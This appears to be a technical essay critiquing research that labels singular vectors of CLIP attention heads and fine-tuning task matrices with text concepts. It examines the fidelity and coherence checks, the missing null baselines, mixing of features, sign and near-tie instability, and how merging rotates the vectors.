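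Ordinary matching pursuit would have picked "invoice" and matched the vector more closely, with a cosine of 0.97 instead of 0.95. But COMP's list, "beach, surfing", looks meaningful, while "beach, invoice" would look like an error. The pool of 1.35 million concepts nearly always contains another phrase that resembles the first choice, so COMP can produce a coherent list even when the vector is a mixture.

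The list also covers only one direction along the vector, because the coefficients can't be negative. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so COMP may decode the wrong direction and SITH may miss some meaningful vectors.

### Checks on the pretrained model

Gentile and colleagues first tested the lists on a pretrained ViT-L-14 from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between a singular vector and its reconstruction from the listed concepts, after mapping the reconstruction back into the residual stream. To measure coherence, they had the language model GPT-5-mini name a common theme for each list and rate the list from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one clear meaning).

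Top-k gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, and going from 5 concepts to 50 hardly improved the reconstructions. Ordinary matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors well, but its lists were often incoherent. Gentile and colleagues consider COMP the best balance between coherence and reconstruction. The same pattern held in all four layers and for the input directions of the last layer.

The coherence ratings are weak evidence about the vectors. COMP selects concepts that resemble one another, so a rating of resemblance partly measures what the algorithm optimized. Top-k shows that a list can be very coherent and still leave out most of the vector. The rating instructions were also generous. One example in the prompt gives the top rating to a list of the color red, a poppy, an apple and a Ferrari, with the theme "red objects". In the CVPR abstract, Gentile and colleagues call the explanations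 "monosemantic", meaning that each has a single meaning, but this is a property of the list rather than the vector. The invented vector above would presumably also get a high rating, despite its "invoice" component.

Fidelity is more informative, and it was modest. In Gentile and colleagues' plot of average fidelity over the last four layers, the scale ends near 0.6, even for lists of 50 concepts. At a cosine of 0.6, a reconstruction accounts for 36% of a vector's squared length.

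The published coefficients limit how closely each list of five concepts can match its vector in the shared space. All the embeddings have length 1, so a weighted sum of concepts can't be longer than the sum of its coefficients. When a least-squares fit approximates a vector of length 1, the length of the reconstruction equals its cosine with that vector. The five coefficients on the "ocean beach" list add up to 0.49, so its cosine is at most 0.49, and the five concepts leave at least three quarters of the vector's squared length unexplained. For a list about the color red, the limit is 0.91, so that list could be a much closer fit.

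Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that no decoder perfectly reconstructs every vector, even with 50 concepts. They think this is probably because some vectors also carry "noisy" information, either without semantic content or irrelevant to the task, that no human concept describes. They also note that fidelity and coherence get worse further from the last layer, both because ConceptNet has mostly high-level concepts and because $P$ fits the residual stream at the end of the model better than at earlier points. The poorer fit at earlier points is also why the layer 3 captions in MASS are so hard to interpret, and here it appears to matter even at layer 20 of 24.

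So we can't tell from a poor reconstruction whether the vector is meaningless, the pool lacks the right words, or the projection has distorted the vector. Some of the lists also mix unrelated concepts. Gentile and colleagues summarize one output direction as "steel + drink" and another as "miscellaneous objects", though both are among the five strongest in their respective attention heads.

#### Matching images

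Gentile and colleagues also checked the concept lists against images. For each singular vector, they searched CC12M for the images whose class token at the same layer aligned most closely with the vector. GPT-5-mini then rated how well four of these images matched the concept list, on a scale from 0 to 2. The ratings were high in all four layers, highest in the last, and better than those for TextSpan's descriptions of whole heads.

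This is better evidence than the coherence ratings because the search uses neither texts nor $P$. If a faulty projection had produced a list about beaches, we would not expect the images to show beaches. The search can also explain lists that look like nonsense. In ViT-H-14, a larger CLIP model, one output direction has the list "vse", "ees", "cses", "jses" and "eses". Gentile and colleagues label it "the letter E", and in the corresponding head of ViT-L-14 the matching images contain watermarks with those letters. The vector seems to respond to spelling, which a reader could easily miss from the list alone.

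The rating instructions were again lenient. The model was told to "be imaginative" and could count symbolic and metaphorical connections, and two images out of four were enough for the top score. Rating the vectors with their lists swapped would show how much of the score comes from this leniency, but the only published comparison is with TextSpan.

#### Replacing the vectors

The third check replaced the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy (accuracy without further training) on ImageNet, Cars, Flowers102 and Oxford Pets. Gentile and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as negligible and conclude that leaving out the unreconstructed parts of the vectors does no harm.

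The more the last layer's attention affects accuracy, the more demanding this test is. For comparison, Gentile and colleagues also set the output of every head in that layer to zero. If accuracy on a dataset falls a lot with the heads zeroed but hardly at all with reconstructed vectors, the reconstructions must preserve something useful. If accuracy hardly falls in either case, almost any replacement would pass the test. Gentile and colleagues plot both accuracies, but their conclusion in the text refers only to the small loss from the reconstructions.

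Even a large gap would not explain the leftover part of the vectors, because a component that resembles none of the class texts hardly affects which class CLIP predicts. The test therefore supports the claim that the lists keep much of what matters for matching these texts, but not the broader claim that the leftover is noise.

### The vectors of fine-tuned models

For the fine-tuning analysis, Gentile and colleagues trained ViT-L-14 on three datasets of closely related classes: Flowers102, Oxford Pets and CUB-200, which has 200 bird species. They updated only the value and output matrices in the last four layers, for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They did this once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which trains fewer parameters by restricting each weight change to a low rank, here 8.

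They then subtracted each head's pretrained value-output matrix from the fine-tuned one, took the SVD of the difference, and ran COMP on the resulting task singular vectors. GPT-5-mini judged whether each list was relevant to the training domain. It answered yes for "the majority" of vectors on all three datasets and with both training methods. Gentile and colleagues plot the exact shares but don't state them in the text.

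| Fine-tuned on | Examples of concepts |
|---|---|
| Flowers102 | alpine flowers, oriental photinia, camelia flower |
| Oxford Pets | english bulldog, bordeaux mastiff, egyptian mau |
| CUB-200 | black catbird, red legged tinamous, chiffchaff |

These examples are much more specific than "Image of a car". They also suggest that the vectors point to a general region of dogs or birds rather than the exact classes. Of the three pet breeds, only the Egyptian Mau is in the dataset, which has American bulldogs but no English ones.

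This is the broadest evidence so far that task singular vectors carry the meaning of their domains. It covers whole sets of vectors instead of one caption per task, and it includes two training methods. Its strength depends mostly on what the judge needed to see to answer yes.

### What counted as relevant

Gentile and colleagues gave the judge the name of the domain and asked whether the list had at least one concept related to it. They defined the domains broadly. For Flowers102, anything about nature counted, including trees and outdoor environments. For Oxford Pets, any animal counted. For CUB-200, any animal counted, as did animal habitats and colors typical of birds.

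Each list has five concepts and passes if at least one is relevant, so a high share of lists can pass by chance. If each concept had a 13% chance of being relevant, independently of the others, half of all lists would pass. The true chance rate would be lower because COMP makes the concepts on a list similar to one another, so they are far from independent. If the five were always all relevant or all irrelevant, only 13% of lists would pass.

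The lists for the pretrained model show that this is a practical problem. The main paper gives four examples, about the color red, winter, beaches and pairs of people. Under the Flowers102 prompt, the winter list should pass because it contains "barren trees in winter", and the beach list because it contains "ocean beach", even though neither vector comes from fine-tuning on flowers.

Other lists would pass by accident. In a head for materials, the list for one output direction consists of leather goods and "leather flower", a common name for some kinds of clematis. In a head for colors, the list for a yellow and blue direction includes "nashville warbler", presumably because the bird has those colors. The judge would count the first list as relevant to flowers and the second as relevant to birds, though Gentile and colleagues interpret the vectors as leather and yellow-blue.

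However, most of the other lists printed for the pretrained ViT-L-14 are about rooms, clothes, couples or colors, not plants, so the chance rate is probably well below 100%. But these lists come from heads that illustrate clear themes, none of which is nature, so we can't use them to estimate the rate for all 4,096 vectors.

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the share of relevant lists among pretrained vectors, random vectors, or vectors from a model trained on a different domain. Without such a baseline, "the majority" is hard to interpret. If 55% of the vectors passed, the result would be impressive against a pretrained rate of 10%, but a pretrained rate of 50% would mean that fine-tuning had added very little. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* argues more generally that methods for finding concepts in CLIP lack statistical rigor.

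The pretrained comparison matters especially because of how the difference matrix arises. Write $W_O'$ and $W_V'$ for the fine-tuned matrices. Then

$$W_O'W_V' - W_OW_V = W_O\,(W_V' - W_V) + (W_O' - W_O)\,W_V' .$$

Every output of the first term is a combination of the columns of the pretrained $W_O$, which span the same 64-dimensional space as the head's original output directions (if $W_V$ has full rank). If training changed only $W_V$, a head whose output directions already represented plant concepts would have task singular vectors that also represent plant concepts, whatever the training dataset. The second term can add new output directions, but Gentile and colleagues don't separate the two contributions.

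A simple improvement would be to hide the domain from the judge. The coherence-rating prompt already has GPT-5-mini name a theme without suggesting one. Using it on the task singular vectors would show how often the model names "flowers" or "birds" without being told the domain. Another option would be to judge the Flowers102 lists with the Oxford Pets prompt. Swapping the Oxford Pets and CUB-200 lists would be less useful because both prompts accept any animal.

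The share also counts every vector equally, whatever its singular value. The difference between two matrices of rank 64 can have rank 128, so full fine-tuning can produce up to 128 vectors per head. With LoRA, the change in each of the two matrices has rank at most 8, so there can be at most 16 vectors per head. Gentile and colleagues do not state how many they counted or break the share down by singular value. The examples for flowers come from the "top" vectors, but the overall share doesn't show whether relevance declines at smaller singular values. If the bottom half of the vectors passed as often as the top half, a large singular value would not indicate meaning.

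### Small changes to the pretrained vectors

Gentile and colleagues also compared each head's singular vectors before and after fine-tuning, using the whole value-output matrix rather than the difference. They found the vectors "remarkably stable". In the abstract, they conclude that fine-tuning "primarily reweights a stable semantic basis" instead of learning entirely new features.

Their measure pairs each pretrained output direction with a similar fine-tuned one. It multiplies the absolute cosine of the $n$-th pair by the two singular values to get $s_n$, and combines the pairs into a score between 0 and 1:

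$$\mathrm{Sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (\sigma_n \sigma_n')^2}} .$$

The score multiplies singular values together and then squares the result, so the strongest directions dominate. Suppose a head has two directions with singular values of 10 and 5, and fine-tuning leaves the first unchanged but replaces the second with one at right angles to both. If the singular values stay the same, $s_1$ is 100 and $s_2$ is 0. The score is then $\sqrt{10000/10625}$, or 0.97, which would indicate near-perfect stability even though half of the head's directions have changed completely.

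High similarity also does not establish that fine-tuning mainly reweights the singular vectors. Reweighting would change the singular values and leave the vectors fixed, but the measure compares only the vectors. Elsewhere, Gentile and colleagues describe the same result as fine-tuning that "subtly reorients" the basis, which is a different claim because reorienting changes the vectors themselves.

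If fine-tuning changed only the singular values, the task singular vectors would be the same as those of the pretrained matrix, apart from signs and order. "Alpine flowers" would then describe a direction that CLIP already had and that fine-tuning made stronger or weaker. If fine-tuning also rotated the directions, the same list could describe something new. Computing the cosine between each task singular vector and the pretrained singular vectors of its head would distinguish these cases, but Gentile and colleagues do not report it.

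Reweighting can be enough to adapt the model. *CLIP-SVD* (Koleilat et al., 2026) adapted CLIP through its singular values, using only 0.04% of its parameters, and outperformed earlier methods on 11 natural-image and 10 biomedical datasets with few training examples. But this doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning does when it can change all the parameters.

### The gap between these models and merged ones

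Gentile and colleagues didn't merge any models, and their vectors differ from those in TSV-Merge. SITH decomposes the product of two matrices for one head at a time, while TSV-Merge decomposes each stored weight matrix for a whole layer. A left singular vector of the full output matrix can combine contributions from all 16 heads, so a SITH vector described by a list such as "english bulldog" has no exact counterpart among the vectors that TSV-Merge keeps, even before TSV-Merge rotates them to make the tasks orthogonal.

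The training also differed. Merging checkpoints usually come from fine-tuning the entire image encoder, so their changes are spread over all layers and include the MLPs. Gentile and colleagues changed only the value and output matrices of the last four layers, where the projection into the shared space works best, so any adaptation to flowers had to happen there. If the whole encoder were trained, some of that adaptation could happen in the MLPs or earlier layers, and the late attention heads might have fewer readable vectors.

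## What the mathematics says about the largest directions

TSV-Merge keeps only the vectors with the largest singular values, and Gentile and colleagues took their flower examples from the top-ranked vectors. Both choices treat a large singular value as a sign of importance, although it measures only the size of the weight change.

Of all inputs of length 1, the task matrix stretches $v_1$ most, by a factor of $\sigma_1$. Of those at right angles to $v_1$, it stretches $v_2$ most, and so on. Keeping the top $k$ parts leaves a squared error of $\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \sigma_{k+2}^2 + \dots$, the smallest possible by the Eckart–Young theorem.

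The theorem treats all input directions alike, but real tokens have much larger components along some directions than others. If $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the tokens $x$ that reach a layer, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by an average squared amount of $\lVert \Delta C^{1/2}\rVert_F^2$. The best low-rank approximation of fine-tuning's effect on these tokens therefore comes from the SVD of $\Delta C^{1/2}$, not $\Delta$. For example, if $\sigma_1$ is 10 and $\sigma_2$ is 1, but a typical token has a component of 0.01 along $v_1$ and 5 along $v_2$, the first singular direction changes the output by 0.1 and the second by 5.

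### Two features that mix

The theorem doesn't imply that a singular vector is a single learned feature, though the field's vocabulary often suggests it. Qiu, Wu and Yao (2025), in *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging*, call the singular vectors of a task matrix "singular features". They appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent things as sums of feature vectors, and count it as an advantage that singular vectors are perpendicular. But the hypothesis doesn't require features to be perpendicular, and the SVD returns perpendicular vectors for every matrix.

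An invented example shows what happens when features overlap. Suppose fine-tuning on cars teaches a layer two responses. Tokens with a wheel point along $a = (1, 0)$, and the layer learns to add 3 units along the output direction $e_1$. Tokens with a windshield point along $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the layer learns to add 2 units along $e_2$, which is perpendicular to $e_1$. The task matrix is

$$\Delta W = 3\,e_1 a^\top + 2\,e_2 b^\top = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 1.2 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

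Its singular values are about 3.30 and 1.46, and its right singular vectors compare with the two features as follows.

| Vector | Cosine with $a$ (wheel) | Cosine with $b$ (windshield) |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1 = (0.97, 0.22)$ | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| $v_2 = (-0.22, 0.97)$ | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The leading vector is mostly "wheel" with some "windshield" mixed in. No singular vector represents the windshield feature alone, and that feature lies closer to $v_1$ than to $v_2$. The output vectors are mixed too, even though $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular. The vector $u_1$ has a cosine of 0.89 with $e_1$ and 0.46 with $e_2$.

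The mixing follows from the Eckart-Young theorem. Keeping the wheel response and dropping the windshield response would leave a squared error of 4, while keeping $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ leaves 2.12. The best rank-one approximation is a blend because a blend captures some of both features.

If the two responses are equally strong, no singular vector matches the wheel feature either. The singular vectors point along $a + b$ and $a - b$. The sum has a cosine of 0.89 with each feature, and the difference has a cosine of 0.45 with one and −0.45 with the other. "Wheel minus windshield" isn't a natural concept, but a decoder would still return the nearest text in its pool.

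The SVD is guaranteed to recover the original features only if their input directions are perpendicular, their output directions are perpendicular, and their strengths all differ. A residual stream 768 numbers wide can contain at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If CLIP represents more features than that, some of their directions can't be perpendicular to each other.

Mixing weakens claims about single vectors much more than claims about the domain. Wheels and windshields are both parts of cars, so "image of a car" would be a fair caption for $a + b$. The pair $v_1, v_2$ also spans the same plane as $a$ and $b$. A group of vectors can therefore be about cars even if none of them represents a single concept. This is a problem for Crisostomi's "direct correspondence", but not for the weaker claim that the Cars subspace contains car-related directions.

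One can also choose which matrix to decompose. Before taking the SVD, Qiu and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each task matrix to zero, and on ViT-B-32 their method worked best when they kept fewer than 40% of the entries. They think keeping more lets noise spoil the singular vectors. If they are right, the singular vectors that TSV-Merge takes from untrimmed matrices contain some of this noise, and a decoder might label the vectors from trimmed matrices differently.

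### Signs and near ties

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. This matters most when the vector is a contrast $a - b$, such as wheels minus windshields, because a decoder that reads only one end may describe windshields instead of wheels. If most image tokens have a component on the same side, one can choose the sign that points to that side and label it. If the tokens are spread over both sides, both ends need a label.

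Near ties between singular values are a more serious problem. Consider the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}10.1 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 9.9 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without its small off-diagonal entries, the matrix would have singular values 10.1, 9.9 and 1, and $v_1$ would point along the first axis. The small entries turn $v_1$ by about 23 degrees but tilt the plane that $v_1$ and $v_2$ span by less than one degree. If the middle entry were 5 instead of 9.9, $v_1$ would turn by a little over one degree.

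A theorem of Wedin, which extends earlier work by Davis and Kahan on symmetric matrices, makes this general. Let $E$ be a disturbance of the matrix, $\lVert E\rVert$ its largest singular value, and $\theta$ the largest angle between the old and new spans of the top $k$ vectors. Then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1} - \lVert E\rVert},$$

provided the denominator is positive. In the example $\lVert E\rVert$ is 0.2. For the plane ($k = 2$) the bound is 0.2/8.7, which limits the tilt to 1.3 degrees. For $v_1$ alone the denominator is zero, and the theorem gives no protection at all.

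In a real task matrix, most singular values are probably close to their neighbors. If there are 768 of them, they all lie between 0 and $\sigma_1$, so the average gap is at most 0.13% of $\sigma_1$. If someone fine-tuned on Cars again with the images in a different order, the fortieth singular vector could easily be a different mixture of its neighbors, with a different concept list.

This affects SITH more than the MASS router. SITH labels vectors one at a time, so its lists are vulnerable wherever singular values are close together. The MASS router uses only $V_iV_i^\top$, which depends on the span of the vectors and doesn't change if they are flipped or rotated within it. But the span is stable only if there is a gap between the last singular value kept and the first one dropped. TSV-Merge keeps the top 1/$T$ of the components whether or not there is such a gap, so the last few vectors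 it keeps may be somewhat arbitrary.

Fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds would show how much of this matters in practice. A label that reappears for the same vector in both runs would be more credible than one from a single run.

### How a training step changes a layer

So far the task matrix could have been any matrix. Training restricts what it can contain. Take a layer that computes $y = Wx$, and let $g_n$ be the error signal for token $n$, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

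$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_n g_n x_n^\top .$$

Each row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the inputs, so every right singular vector with a nonzero singular value lies in the span of the inputs. The corresponding left singular vectors lie in the span of the error signals.

For CLIP, the span alone is a weak restriction. ViT-B-32 splits a 224-pixel image into 49 patches and adds a class token, so 16 images supply 800 tokens, which can span all 768 dimensions. The weighting has more effect, because directions that are strong in many inputs and coincide with large errors dominate the sum.

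The average input can be one of these. Write each input as $x_n = \mu + d_n$, where $\mu$ is the mean over all $N$ tokens, and let $\bar g$ be the mean error signal. Then

$$\sum_n g_n x_n^\top = N\,\bar g\,\mu^\top + \sum_n g_n d_n^\top .$$

The term with $\mu$ has rank one. If the mean is large and the errors do not average out, this term can become the largest part of the weight change.

Suppose a layer sees four MNIST images, two of an 8 and two of a 3. The first input coordinate represents "white glyph on black" and equals 10 for all four. The second is 1 for each 8 and −1 for each 3. If the layer has a single output and the errors are 1, 1, −0.6 and −0.6, the sum of the inputs weighted by their errors is (8, 3.2). This sum has a cosine of 0.93 with the first coordinate, which can't help to tell an 8 from a 3. If the errors are balanced at 1, 1, −1 and −1, the sum is (0, 4) because the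 mean input, (10, 0), cancels. The mean therefore matters most when the model's errors are one-sided across the whole domain, for example when it favors one class for every image.

CLIP's normalisation step does not prevent this, because it subtracts the average of each token's 768 entries, whereas $\mu$ is the average token across the dataset.

This could explain the MASS captions. CLIP already represented cars before fine-tuning, so the late-layer tokens of car photographs probably share a car-like component. Fine-tuning can put this component into the leading input direction even if the layer learns nothing new about cars. The caption would then correctly describe the layer's inputs during training but be little evidence of what the layer learned.

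Fine-tuning a model on car photographs with shuffled labels would test this explanation, because the model would get the same images but no useful information about car models. If its vectors still decoded to "image of a car", the caption would reflect the images. Another check would be to remove the component along $\mu$ from each vector and decode what remains.

Research on other networks makes it plausible that the mean plays a large role. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the mean activation stays closely aligned with the top singular direction of the activations, often with a cosine near 1. That result concerns activations, not weight changes. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyzes gradients in two-layer networks. It shows that two rank-one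 terms dominate the gradient of the input weights, and that one of them aligns with a rank-one spike in the input data. A strong mean is an example of such a spike.

The errors also matter. In a simplified two-layer model with squared-error loss, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives that the earliest weight changes align with the leading singular directions of the product of the errors and the layer's features. A direction that is strong in the inputs but unrelated to the errors would not be a leading direction of this product. Without measurements on CLIP, we can't say how much of a leading task singular vector comes from the mean.

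### From one step to a whole fine-tuning run

Over the many steps of fine-tuning, the inputs to a layer change as the earlier layers learn. In *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue that these inputs change little. If the learning rate is small and the run is short, each row of the final task matrix remains close to a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and the paper bounds the error in terms of the learning rates.

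The paper compared the inputs to the layers of ViT-B-32 before and after fine-tuning. In most layers, one minus the cosine between the old and new input was below 0.4, which the paper describes as high consistency. This limit is generous, since 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, but many layers may be well below it.

The merging method from Cheng and colleagues offers a more direct test, because it uses the rows of the task matrices as stand-ins for the missing training inputs. When they replaced these rows with random vectors, the merged model performed poorly, and using more of the rows gave steadily better results. The task matrices therefore seem to contain information about the inputs. However, that information could be about backgrounds and average brightness as easily as about concepts, and the test used whole sets of rows rather than singular vectors.

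In the thesis, Crisostomi goes further and equates task vectors with gradients, but this holds exactly only under strong assumptions. Training must use gradient descent on the full dataset with a fixed step size $\eta$ and last one epoch. An epoch is then a single step, so the task vector is $-\eta$ times the gradient at the pretrained weights. For longer training, Crisostomi shows that the results of task arithmetic and joint training on all tasks differ by a term of order $\eta^2$, which depends on the curvature of the losses. The explicit bound on this term applies to feed-forward networks with bounded weights and inputs, bounded derivatives of the activation function, and cross-entropy loss.

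CLIP's image encoders fall outside that bound because they are transformers. The proof also doesn't cover training on small batches with momentum, or the common optimizers Adam and AdamW, as Crisostomi acknowledges. With batches of 128 images, one epoch on PCAM takes about 2,000 steps, instead of the single step it would take with the whole dataset in one batch.

Adam also breaks the simple link between weight changes and inputs. It divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, which on the first step leaves only the signs. For a single input of (3, 1), gradient descent changes the weights along (3, 1), while Adam changes them along (1, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0.89, so Adam's change still points largely, but not exactly, along the input.

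Crisostomi's measurements suggest that the gradient view is still a rough guide in practice. The first epoch had the largest gradients, and the accumulated change after ten epochs still had a cosine above 0.6 with the change after one. At a cosine of 0.6, though, only 36% of the accumulated change's squared length lies along the direction of the first epoch's change.

Crisostomi also uses the gradient view to explain why a few parts of each task matrix are enough, since researchers have repeatedly found gradients to have low rank. But the mean term $N\bar g\mu^\top$ has rank one, so a task matrix that consisted largely of the domain's average look would also tend to have low rank.

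### Separating signal from noise

Random-matrix theory can help identify singular values that are too large to be noise. A 768 × 768 matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ has singular values between 0 and about $2s\sqrt{768}$, or $55s$, distributed according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. According to *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (2025), adding a low-rank signal leaves this distribution unchanged and produces isolated singular values outside it. A singular value well above $55s$ is therefore evidence of structure.

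In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) applied this idea to the weight changes of fine-tuned language models. They used a stricter threshold from Gavish and Donoho, which minimizes the expected error in reconstructing the signal. For a square matrix of width $n$, the threshold is about $2.31s\sqrt{n}$. Since $s$ is unknown, they estimated it from the median singular value, which puts the threshold at 2.86 times the median.

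In one MLP matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, only 30 of 3,072 singular values were above the threshold. Abro and Tahir then deleted everything below the threshold in 14 fine-tuned models. The models kept 97% of their accuracy on the fine-tuning task on average. However, they kept only 73% of the gains that fine-tuning had produced on other benchmarks, so the deleted part was probably not all noise.

If CLIP's task matrices had the same share of outliers as language models, about 8 of their 768 singular values would be outliers. TSV-Merge keeps 96 per task in the eight-task setting, so most of the vectors in its task subspaces would come from the bulk. CLIP's share may differ, but running the same calculation on its checkpoints would take little compute.

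Passing the threshold also doesn't mean a vector is accurate. For a single signal in a large square matrix, let $\theta$ be the signal's strength divided by $s\sqrt{n}$. The standard result is that its singular vector has a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 1/\theta^2}$ with the true direction if $\theta$ is above 1, and close to zero otherwise. A signal exactly at the Gavish–Donoho threshold has $\theta = \sqrt{3}$, which gives a cosine of 0.82, or an error of about 35 degrees. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) proposes judging thresholds by this kind of cosine.

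The formula also shows that a real feature with $\theta$ below 1 leaves no visible outlier, so a small singular value is weak evidence that a direction lacks meaning. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their method deletes small components "regardless of semantic importance".

#### Structure without a concept

A large singular value also doesn't show that a direction has meaning. Adding $0.1s$, a tenth of the noise level, to every entry of the random matrix above raises the largest singular value to about $87s$, far above the edge at $55s$. Its right singular vector points roughly along (1, 1, …, 1). The test correctly shows that the matrix isn't pure noise, but the direction reflects only a small upward shift in all the weights. In a fine-tuned image model, a shared background, a low image resolution or a rotated set of characters could also produce a singular value above the edge.

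In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the right singular vectors of each weight matrix in three pretrained language models with the directions along which the layer's inputs vary most. In one BERT matrix with 768-dimensional inputs, the vectors with outlying singular values had cosines above 0.5 with one of these directions. Vectors in the bulk matched much less well. For a random vector, the best match would have a cosine only a little over 0.1.

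They interpret the outliers as learned features, but the comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that outlying vectors follow the statistics of the inputs. This effect is separate from the one in the MNIST example, since they subtracted the mean first. A high-variance direction can be either a concept or something like brightness.

Staats and colleagues also found that the vectors for some of the smallest singular values matched the inputs, and that removing small singular values after fine-tuning hurt performance considerably. This is compatible with the success of truncated task matrices because the study decomposed the whole weight matrix. Fine-tuning can make a large change along a direction in which the pretrained weights were small. That direction would have a small singular value in the full matrix and a large one in the task matrix.

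A direction can even have a large singular value and a clear label and still be of no use for the task. *Beyond Components* (2025) gives an example from a language model that has to choose between "he" and "she". The strongest direction of one attention head has a singular value of 22.07 and decodes to feminine words. Yet a learned mask, which weights each direction by its use in this task, sets it almost to zero because, like the white-on-black coordinate in MNIST, it barely varies between the cases the model has to tell apart, here male and female examples.

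### How orthogonalizing turns the vectors

Merging changes the vectors again. Suppose two tasks each keep one unit vector, and the two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, so they are 37 degrees apart. TSV-Merge replaces them with the nearest perpendicular pair. It treats both vectors equally, so each turns away from the other by about 27 degrees, half of the 53 degrees needed to make them perpendicular. The cosine between each new vector and its original is 0.89.

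| Cosine between the two vectors | Each turns by | Cosine with its original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6° | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 36° | 0.81 |

A label read before merging therefore fits the merged direction less exactly, and the loss is systematic. For vectors $p$ and $q$ with a cosine of 0.8, the replacement for $p$ is $1.49p - 0.75q$, which subtracts much of what the two tasks share. If the text "white character on black" has a cosine of 0.5 with both vectors, its cosine with the new vector falls to 0.37. For a text with a cosine of 0.5 with $p$ but only 0.2 with $q$, the cosine with the new vector rises to 0.60. For tasks such as MNIST and EMNIST, the merged direction should thus shift from what their images have in common toward what distinguishes them.

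Such overlaps are easy to miss when comparing whole models. *No Task Left Behind* reports that task vectors, which put all of a model's weight changes into one long list, are typically close to perpendicular across tasks. But two weight changes $e_1a^\top$ and $e_2a^\top$ are perpendicular in this sense whenever $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular, even though they share the input direction $a$. The gradient view suggests that tasks with similar images will often share input directions, regardless of their output directions.

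Many small overlaps also add up. If eight tasks each kept 96 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average cosine between a vector and its replacement would be about 0.86, a turn of roughly 31 degrees. But this change is spread over hundreds of unrelated directions, so it should affect any single caption less than a close overlap with one other task would.

The rotation depends on the truncation. If every task kept all 768 directions of a square matrix, the same procedure would only divide each vector by $\sqrt{T}$, without changing its direction. The labels would still apply exactly, but the tasks would interfere as much as they do under simple averaging.

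Layer depth probably matters as well. Crisostomi measured the overlap between the singular vectors of different tasks in ViT-B-32, giving more weight to those with large singular values. The overlap was highest in the early layers, so a label from layer 10 is more likely to survive merging than one from layer 3.

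## How often a meaningless direction gets a plausible label

TextSpan and COMP each pick the best candidate in their pool, however poor it is, so even a vector of random numbers gets a label. The label "Image of a car" is evidence that a vector relates to cars only if unrelated vectors rarely get such a label. The rate at which they do is the null baseline.

### Chance matches in a caption pool

Geometry gives part of this baseline. ViT-B-32 shares a 512-dimensional space with texts, and the cosine between a random direction in that space and any one caption is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. But a decoder picks the best match from a pool of captions, and the pool that Gandelsman and colleagues built for TextSpan has 3,498 sentences. The largest of 3,498 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the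 mean, so the best match has a cosine near 0.16. A caption chosen in advance would score that high for only about one random direction in 6,000.

A random direction is likely to have a closer match in a larger pool. In the 768 dimensions of ViT-L-14's shared space, its best match rises from about 0.13 with 3,498 captions to about 0.18 with ConceptNet's 1.35 million concepts. Gentile and colleagues compared four pools on the pretrained model and found that ConceptNet gave the most faithful reconstructions with every decoder. They take this as confirmation that ConceptNet better captures the semantic content of the weights. Some of the improvement would also appear with random vectors, but they don't report how much.

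Five concepts together fit a random direction better than one does. Five nearly perpendicular best matches from 1.35 million independent candidates would reconstruct a random direction with a cosine of about 0.37. The cosine for the "ocean beach" list is at most 0.49, not far above that. The comparison is rough because COMP gives up some fit for coherence and many ConceptNet entries are near-duplicates. Both would lower the chance figure, which could be measured by running COMP on random vectors.

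Chance overlaps are larger still for a group of vectors. The subspace spanned by 96 random perpendicular directions in a 768-dimensional residual stream contains, on average, one eighth of the squared length of any text embedding that $P^\top$ maps back into the stream. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.35 between the text and the subspace. The best match among 3,498 texts would have a cosine of about 0.44. The table of MASS captions does not include cosines to compare with these values.

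If captions were spread evenly, the probability that a random vector gets a fitting label would equal the share of captions in the pool that fit the task. For example, 35 of the 3,498 captions are about vehicles, so a random vector would get a vehicle caption about 1% of the time. The figures above don't measure this probability.

CLIP's text vectors for real captions lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly, so each one consists of a large part that all captions share and a smaller deviation. Suppose the shared part has length 0.8 and the deviation has length 0.6. A random vector's overlap with the shared part shifts every caption's score equally, so the ranking depends only on the deviations. Their contributions have a standard deviation of 0.6 × 0.044, or about 0.027, so the top caption scores about 0.095 above the shared part's contribution. A caption with a deviation of 0.7 reaches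 that score roughly six times as often as one with a deviation of 0.6, so unusual captions make up far more than their share of chance matches.

Subtracting the average text embedding and rescaling, as SITH does, removes this advantage but doesn't correct for topics that have many captions. After finding patterns such as colors in their first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences about them, so a direction has more chances to match those topics. The matrix $P$ also stretches some directions more than others. For a fair comparison, a random vector should therefore start in the residual stream and pass through the same steps as a real one.

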